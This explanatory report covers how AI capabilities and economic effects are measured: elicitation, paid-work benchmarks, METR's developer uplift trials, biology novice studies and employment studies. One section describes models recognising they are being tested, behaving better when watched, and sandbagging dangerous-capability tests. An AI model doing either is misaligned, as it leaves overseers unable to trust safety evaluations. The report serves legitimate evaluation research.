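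Longer tasks widen the range of the test, but calibrating them takes a lot of expert time. Timing several experts on a one-week task takes several weeks of work, so evaluators may have to estimate how long a person would need for the longest tasks. The tasks also still differ from most jobs. In January, METR (2026) pointed out that its tasks were self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person. It therefore could not say whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project unsupervised or only with regular feedback from a manager.

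### Giving the model suitable tools and effort

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. It includes writing good instructions, providing tools such as a web browser, and allowing enough computing time and attempts. If testers do this badly, a low score may reflect their set-up rather than the model's ability.

The effect of elicitation varies. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR found no significant difference when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. But the article also describes a test by Epoch in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists. Epoch believed this work would take an engineer weeks, far longer than the model's 12-hour horizon would suggest. The task was well defined, because the original program showed exactly what the copy should do, so the result may be due as much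 to the task as to the model.

Unequal set-ups can also make a new model look better than its predecessors. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while OpenAI's chart compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter may well be realistic, since commercial products can preserve reasoning in the same way, but the unequal conditions make the size of the improvement harder to interpret.

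Published scores for the same benchmark can differ for no obvious reason. The United Nations panel puts the best FrontierMath score in January 2025 at 19% on tiers 1 to 3, whereas Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put it at about 10% at the start of that year, without naming a tier. Different problems, models or tools could explain the gap. Anyone measuring progress should compare scores from the same evaluator, using the same test version and set-up.

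The right amount of elicitation depends on the question. To find out whether a model could help someone do something dangerous, testers should use the best tools and instructions they can devise, because a determined user might do the same. To predict what the payment team will get, they should use the product and budget the team will have. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but the team benefits only if someone can tell which of the five fixes is right.

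### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It is a particular problem for alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has an opportunity to do otherwise. If a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test, it may not do so in ordinary use.

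Researchers look for evaluation awareness in several ways. They read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They can show the model records of tests and of real use, and count how often it tells them apart. They can also run the same task in more and less realistic settings and compare the model's behaviour. This comparison is the most informative because it measures both whether the model notices the difference and whether its behaviour changes.

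In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. According to METR's notes on the work, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Similarly, OpenAI reported in safety documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

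Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 300 test runs. When no failures occur in *n* independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 1%. Now suppose the model's reasoning shows that it recognised the test in 200 of the runs. The other 100 runs can rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and that bound is too low if the model also recognised some of those tests without its reasoning showing it. The 200 runs still show that the model can behave well, but they provide little evidence about what it does when it does not suspect a test.

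Evaluation awareness makes low capability scores harder to interpret than high ones. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating or remembering the answer has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A model that scores low might have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, because a low score there is reassuring. To check for it, testers can compare the score with the model's performance on related tasks, or train the model briefly on the task. If a little training raises the score suddenly, the model probably had the ability already.

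### Tests that use paid work

One way to bring tests closer to real work is to build them from paid jobs. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, contains 240 freelance projects together worth $144,000, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cover fields including architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

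The best agent achieved 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the top rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for 41.3% runs from about 35% to 48%, so the rise since 2025 is far too large to be chance. Better models may not explain the whole rise, because the newer models in the July results also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

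GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers a wider range of office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi lists a second, internal version of GDPval among OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. More recent results are harder to compare with the earlier ones because a change of version can itself raise or lower scores, and outsiders cannot run an internal test to check whether it did.

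In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems matched professionals on nearly half of one set of paid tasks and on one in forty of another. Both figures can be right because the tasks differ, so the claim that a model "matches professionals at paid work" is hard to interpret without knowing which work was tested.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. They also point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want, and revise the work when they change their minds. However, the automation rate can also understate usefulness, because it counts an architectural drawing that no client would accept as a failure, even if it would save an architect several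 hours.

### Checking predictions against results in use

The most direct check on a test score is the model's performance at the work itself. *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses data about OpenAI's own researchers, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

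These figures give a rough time horizon for real work. If the two groups of tasks typically take three and six hours, the October odds were 46 to 54 and 35 to 65, so halving the length multiplied the odds by about 1.6. Extending that pattern to other lengths, and doing the same for March, gives these estimates:

| Chance of success | Task length, March | Task length, October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 141 minutes |
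| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

Agents became able to complete much longer tasks some of the time, but the length they could complete reliably barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve far below the lengths OpenAI reported.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar figure using a different method. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from METR basing its task times on a generally skilled programmer, when, as Naam notes, an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would reduce the gaps to factors of about three and four, which messier work could plausibly explain.

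Field results have their own biases. Researchers may assign only tasks that suit the agents, which raises the success rate, or assign harder ones as the agents improve, which hides progress. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a long time to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out.

Smaller organisations can collect field evidence too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The payment team could run a similar test on 100 recent bugs, using the tools and budget it plans to use later. Its engineers would judge each fix without knowing whether a colleague or the agent wrote it.

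Suppose the engineers accept 40 of the 100 fixes. If a bug normally takes an engineer three hours and checking the agent's fix takes half an hour, the agent saves an average of 0.4 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.7 hours per bug. If checking takes an hour and a half, the team loses 0.3 hours per bug. Even if none of the 40 accepted fixes charges a customer twice, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 7%. The team would therefore need a longer trial before it let the agent change the payment system unchecked.

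## Running randomised trials of people with and without AI

Even if the payment team's engineers accept many of an agent's fixes, they may not get more done than they would without AI, because checking the fixes takes time. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a stated alternative, such as internet search. Researchers have run randomised trials to measure uplift among software developers, to see whether AI speeds up their work, and among biology novices, because of concern that AI could help someone do harm.

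### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise people, tasks or model versions. If the payment team randomised people, half of its engineers would use AI for every bug and the others for none. If it randomised tasks, every engineer would fix some bugs with AI and some without, and a coin flip would decide which bugs were fixed with AI.

Randomising tasks usually gives a more precise answer than randomising developers, because each developer works both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Suppose 16 developers do 15 tasks each. Completion times vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of about 60%, and developers' general speed varies with a standard deviation of 30%. The 95% margin of error would be about 15% if tasks were randomised and about 33% if developers were.

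This advantage disappears if the effect of AI carries over from one task to the next. A novice who has learned a technique from a chatbot can't unlearn it for the following task, so trials that involve learning usually have to randomise people. Trials can also randomise model versions, so that everyone has AI but some people get a newer model. This design suits people who refuse to work without AI, but it measures the effect of having a newer model rather than the effect of having AI at all.

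In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR randomised tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed real bugs and features to work on in open-source projects they already contributed to, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers defined each task before the flip, so having AI could not change what counted as one task.

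### What the comparison group may use

An AI tool might help much more than a textbook, slightly more than a search engine and no more than an experienced colleague. A trial's result therefore means little unless readers know what the comparison group could use. When AI was off limits, the developers in METR's trial could use search engines but not generative AI, including autocomplete tools built on language models.

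An internet-only condition has become harder to enforce since search engines began putting AI-written summaries above their results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked language models on their comparison group's devices and network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions.

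Some participants use AI when it is forbidden, and others don't use it when it is allowed. METR's researchers watched screen recordings and found AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where they had forbidden it. Where they had allowed it, developers prompted no model in about 16% of the recordings. The researchers still compared tasks by their random assignment, so they estimated the effect of being allowed to use AI. A manager deciding whether to buy access needs that estimate. Comparing only the tasks in which developers chose to use AI would have undone the randomisation, because developers might choose it for particular kinds of task.

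### Which outcome counts, and for how long

Giving everyone the same task is a simple way to make outcomes comparable. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which programmers built a basic web server as quickly as they could. Becker and colleagues cite a 56% speedup from this trial, but note that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data.

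Field studies use real work, but AI can inflate some of the outcomes they measure without anyone getting more done. Some studies count lines of code or the number of changes programmers submit, and AI may write longer code or lead programmers to split one change into three. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. METR avoided the problem by measuring how long each predefined task took, including the time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

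Completion time can also miss part of AI's effect, because people with AI may take on different work. In a note from May 2026, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. Suppose an analyst spends ten hours a week on reports. With AI the reports take eight hours, and she uses the other two to make charts that would have taken 20 hours by hand. She does her old tasks 1.25 times as fast. Her new mix of work would have taken 30 hours without AI, so she does it three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much to her employer as the reports she used to write in an hour, the value of her work has risen by 10%.

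Researchers should choose one main outcome before they see any results. If they test five independent outcomes and AI affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance. The staff who assessed participants' work did not know who had used AI, although the participants inevitably did.

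A trial has to run long enough for people to learn the tool and finish the work. METR found no clear change in AI's effect over developers' first 50 hours with Cursor, the code editor that most of them used, so inexperience is a less likely explanation for its result. But during a long trial, the AI changes before the trial ends, let alone before the results are published. During the eight weeks of the biology trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the participants with AI received both.

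### Estimating the effect

METR estimated the effect of AI with a regression, a method for separating the influence of several factors on an outcome:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took. *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. *F* is the developer's forecast, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. α sets the baseline, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the remaining variation. Because of the logarithms, the regression measures proportional changes, so going from 10 to 12 minutes counts the same as going from 10 to 12 hours. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1.

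In the 2025 trial, β was about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. With a standard error of about 0.079, the 95% interval for β runs from 0.019 to 0.329. Converting both ends the same way gives METR's published interval, from 2% to 39% longer.

By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. Comparing average times without using the forecasts to adjust for this would have given a slowdown of 34%. The forecasts also had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, so adjusting for them removes about 36% of the variance (0.6²), which is as useful as having roughly 56% more tasks.

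Researchers can safely adjust a trial's results only for information from before the random assignment. If METR had adjusted for the lines of code in each finished task, it would have removed part of the effect it wanted to measure, because AI changes how much code people write.

### METR's 2025 trial

The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

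The developers were reasonably good at judging their work in general. They predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who feels faster cannot check whether AI really saved time. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them has the same problem.

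Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overconfidence in AI, the developers' deep familiarity with their code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. This part of the analysis is tentative, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves few in each.

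METR still found a slowdown when it checked the result in several ways. Among tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when timed from the recordings and 24% when based on the developers' own reports. It was 21% after excluding everyone who had failed to finish a task. METR also assumed an extra hour of review for unreviewed tasks in only one group, then in only the other, and found slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

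It is much less certain how far the result extends beyond these developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data on the assumption that AI's effect varies between populations as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Repeated trials could then plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. This range depends heavily on an assumption from other fields, but it includes variation between populations, which METR's interval of 2% to 39% leaves out. METR's interval describes only how precisely the trial measured the effect on tasks and developers like these. The 16 developers are an unusual group because they know large projects intimately. Becker and colleagues themselves say that programmers working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI.

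### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) and explained why it did not trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
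|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, but the evidence that AI's effect has changed since the first trial is stronger. Tasks done with AI took 1.19 times as long as those done without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long in the later one, a fall of about 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%. However, only ten of the first trial's 16 participants came back, and AI may suit them better or worse than it suits the other six.

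METR (2026) calls the estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part, not wanting to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

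Other problems arose once the work began. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Some ran several AI agents at once and did other work in the meantime, so they could not say how long each task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with AI, or picked different kinds of task because they had agents to help.

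METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates probably understate the gain. It adds that this selection did not affect most developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the developers missing from the trial are the keenest users of AI, and their productivity may have changed most.

### How withheld tasks change the result

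Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, so the true average saving is 26%. The developers know roughly which tasks AI helps most with and don't want to risk having to do those without it.

| Tasks in the trial | Calculation | Saving the trial finds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | (60 × 10% + 40 × 50%) / 100 | 26% |
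| 80, with half of the 40 withheld | (60 × 10% + 20 × 50%) / 80 | 20% |
| 60, with all of the 40 withheld | (60 × 10%) / 60 | 10% |

In this example, randomising by coin flip still creates two comparable groups, and 20% is a correct estimate for the 80 tasks that the developers submitted, but not for all their work. Recruiting more developers who behave in the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 20%.

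Researchers can correct for some of this by asking developers to list every task, including those they refuse to submit, with a forecast for each. If the 20 withheld tasks have similar forecasts to the 20 submitted ones, researchers can restore the figure of 26% by counting each submitted one twice. If developers withhold all 40, researchers have no similar tasks to count twice and can only give a range. Assuming that AI saves between 10% and 80% on the missing tasks, the overall saving is between 10% and 38%.

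Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is more damaging, because it makes the two groups different. Suppose AI has no effect, and each group has nine two-hour tasks and one 20-hour task. With AI, the developers finish everything and average 3.8 hours per task. Without AI, they give up on the longest task and average two hours on the rest. The researchers would conclude that AI nearly doubles the time a task takes. AI can also appear to save time, if people finish only the hard tasks without it, so researchers need to report how many tasks each group dropped and why.

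METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove their reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. METR has also examined 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent to see whether such records could set an upper limit on the time saved.

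Surveys avoid refusals because nobody has to give up AI, but they again rely on people to judge their own gains. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported a median 3x increase in speed and a median 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work. They estimated that the increase in value had been 1.3x in March 2025, during the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown, although for a narrower group of people. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been.

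### Comparing two models on one task

If few people will work without AI, researchers can compare people who use different models. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* argues for this approach. Records of how long people took to do tasks unaided are going out of date, and AI can now do many of those tasks alone. But researchers can always set a new task for people using the current model and people using its successor.

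In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

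This design deals with both kinds of selection in the February results, because participants don't have to give up AI and can't withhold tasks that METR sets. However, the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 work twice as fast as they would alone, then people with Fable 5 work about 3.6 times as fast. The pilot is equally compatible with Opus 4.6 slowing people down to 80% of their unaided speed, in which case the figure for Fable 5 is only about 1.4.

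Testing a thousand people on this one task would show very precisely how much better Fable 5 is for speeding up the script, but not whether the same holds for designing an experiment or writing a paper. The script has a clear target that a computer can measure, and AI has improved fastest on that kind of work. A set of varied tasks would help, but participants can't do the same task twice, so differences in skill wouldn't cancel out as they did in the first trial.

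The ratio of 1.8 also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. The other group's reaching the Opus 4.6 group's final level after 4.4 hours would be only a small lead if the Opus 4.6 group made nearly all its gains in the first five hours, but a large one if it was still improving steadily at the end. Researchers should therefore report each group's progress after every hour, as well as the time needed to reach one level.

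### Three biology studies

In biology, the main question about uplift is whether AI helps people with little training do things that used to require expertise. A comparison group without AI is still feasible because novices have no established way of working with it to give up. Three studies compared novices who had access to AI and the internet with novices who had access to the internet alone.

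| | Los Alamos pilot | Physical laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 laboratory employees without hands-on experience | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices in two groups |
| AI | OpenAI's o1 | Leading models from three companies, mid-2025 | Several leading models, mid-2025 |
| Outcome | Finishing an experiment on the first attempt | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of questions and computer tasks |
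| With AI and without | 3 of 5 and 1 of 5 | 5.2% and 6.6% | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 95% interval | Difference of −16 to +73 percentage points | Ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 | Ratio of 2.63 to 6.87 |

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the smallest trial, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The interval in the table, calculated from the paper's counts, is wide enough to include both a large benefit and a modest harm from AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Counting second attempts, four of the five people with AI succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the comparison group, but its account of the separate attempts adds up to two.

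Romero-Severson and colleagues did not expect statistically significant results, and argue that such studies should concentrate on how people use AI and where they get stuck. They report that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could see and speak, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version in the main study did not do this, but users complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

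Hong and colleagues ran the physical laboratory trial from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and 76 to work without it, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks represented the work of producing a virus, and participants received no technical guidance. Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks, so the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it.

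The results for individual tasks are slightly more favourable to AI. Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, narrowly missing statistical significance. The difference became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but excluding people after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the ratio for a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model is right. The researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so its result carries less weight than the outcome they had registered.

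The participants with AI also got further through the work, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps follow one another, so someone who gets ahead early counts again at each later step.

The computer-based study gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on knowledge, problem-solving and coding, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Four of the tests also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

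A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the starting score. Rises from 5% to 21% and from 20% to 83% are both about fourfold, but the first leaves most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues also describe the largest gain on any one test as about fourfold, so the 4.16 is probably not simply the ratio of two average scores.

### Why the biology results differ

Low statistical power is part of the explanation. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, which meant they needed about 75 people in each group for 90% power. But only 6.6% of the comparison group completed them. At that rate, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting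 a tripling.

This gets worse when people must complete several difficult tasks in a row. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing each of three tasks from 40% to 45%. The chance of completing all three rises only from 6.4% to 9.1%, and researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Even so, low power can't explain the whole difference. A fourfold increase in completion would have meant about 20 successes among the 77 people with AI, but there were four. The interval for the laboratory trial ends at 2.62, just below the start of the interval for the computer-based study. The two ratios measure different outcomes, completing tasks and answering questions, but the laboratory trial is good evidence against a fourfold gain in hands-on success with those models.

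The nature of the work is a more convincing explanation. A chatbot can answer a written question directly, but a person in a laboratory still has to carry out the advice and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see how things are done. The models also made mistakes that novices could not recognise. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

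Novices may also use AI poorly. In the computer-based study, the models alone often did better than novices using them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more, or who showed it more images, were more successful, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both studies might have found larger effects if participants had had better training or easier interfaces.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers ran the computer-based study. Ten of its participants, who did the written and multiple-choice tests, switched between having AI and not having it in a fixed order rather than at random. Most people who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues note that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave those without AI little reason to persist with a hard question, while those with AI could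 get an answer with far less effort. Part of the gain may therefore reflect effort rather than ability.

The choice of models matters less, because both of the larger studies used leading systems from mid-2025. Safeguards probably don't explain the gap either. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and 89.6% of participants in the computer-based study reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite safeguards.

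The Los Alamos pilot is consistent with either result. Its comparison group also did fairly well, perhaps because an expert helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that a task shows uplift only if few people can complete it without AI, and they found theirs too easy. The laboratory trial's task was too hard, and hardly anyone in either group finished it. A larger pilot could help researchers find a suitably difficult task before they commit to a full trial.

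To find out how much the type of work matters, researchers could give the same novices written questions and laboratory tasks on the same subject, with a new random assignment to AI or the internet. If AI greatly improved the answers but not the laboratory work, differences in participants, models and pay could not explain the difference. The trial would need current models, because Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

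## Measuring effects on jobs and output

Randomised trials can measure how AI affects a few hundred people over several weeks, but nobody can make half of a country's firms work without AI for years. Economists therefore often use difference-in-differences to estimate effects on jobs, pay and output. This method compares how two groups changed over the same period, when AI affected one more than the other.

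### How a difference-in-differences study works

Researchers first choose a measure of exposure, meaning how much AI could affect each worker. Many start with a list of the tasks in each occupation and judge which ones a chatbot could speed up. If it could speed up six of a customer service agent's ten tasks, the occupation might score 0.6. This score doesn't measure use, so an occupation can score highly even if nobody in it has tried a chatbot. To measure use, researchers can study records of the tasks people bring to chatbots, or ask workers whether they use one.

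The next step is to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI arrived. Most studies take November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the dividing line. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a US payroll company, that cover millions of workers. Their summary of the latest revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives figures for workers aged 22 to 25 that make a compact example. Employment in November 2022 is set to 100:

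| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | about 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | about 110 |

If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, it would have reached 110. It was 89, which is 19% lower (89/110 ≈ 0.81). The comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring.

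The 19% gap is AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before November 2022. If the exposed occupations had already been falling behind by 2% a year, that trend alone would have produced a gap of about 7% over the following 43 months. Removing it would leave a 13% gap (1 − 0.81/0.93) to be explained by AI and everything else that changed after November 2022.

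Finally, researchers test other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared, and may have hurt the technology firms that employ many workers exposed to AI. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates but differ in their exposure to AI. They can also repeat the analysis without technology firms, or check whether the gap stopped growing when interest rates stopped rising.

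### Young workers in the United States

The often-quoted 15% gap for young American workers comes from data up to July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the estimate to 19% in August 2026. They find no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has changed little so far.

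The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for exposure to interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it more to support their own work. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

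Other results weaken the case. Some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. The second result is hard to interpret because adjusting for education removes a bias if demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, but removes part of AI's effect if demand fell because AI can do what new graduates used to do.

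The payroll sample also shows larger gaps than national surveys do, especially in education, health care and public administration. After the data processing was improved, estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Other researchers have reached similar results with different data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found declines in junior employment. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes studies from the United States and the United Kingdom in which hiring of young exposed workers fell from 2022 onward. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so any fall earlier that year must have had another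 cause. Frank and colleagues raise this objection in *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026).

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, that figure would not be the share of young people's jobs that AI destroyed, because the gap also widens when people move into less exposed occupations. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and AI leads employers in the exposed ones to hire 50 fewer. If those 50 people find work in the less exposed occupations, employment is 950 in the exposed group and 1,050 in the other. The method gives a gap of 9.5%, although exposed employment fell by 5% and total employment did not change.

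### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured chatbot adoption directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the 2024 survey. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations.

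After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. A study with data from 2024 alone would have been misleading. Compared with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, users earned about 9% more that year if their employers encouraged it and 4% more if they did not, but the registers show that both groups of users already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

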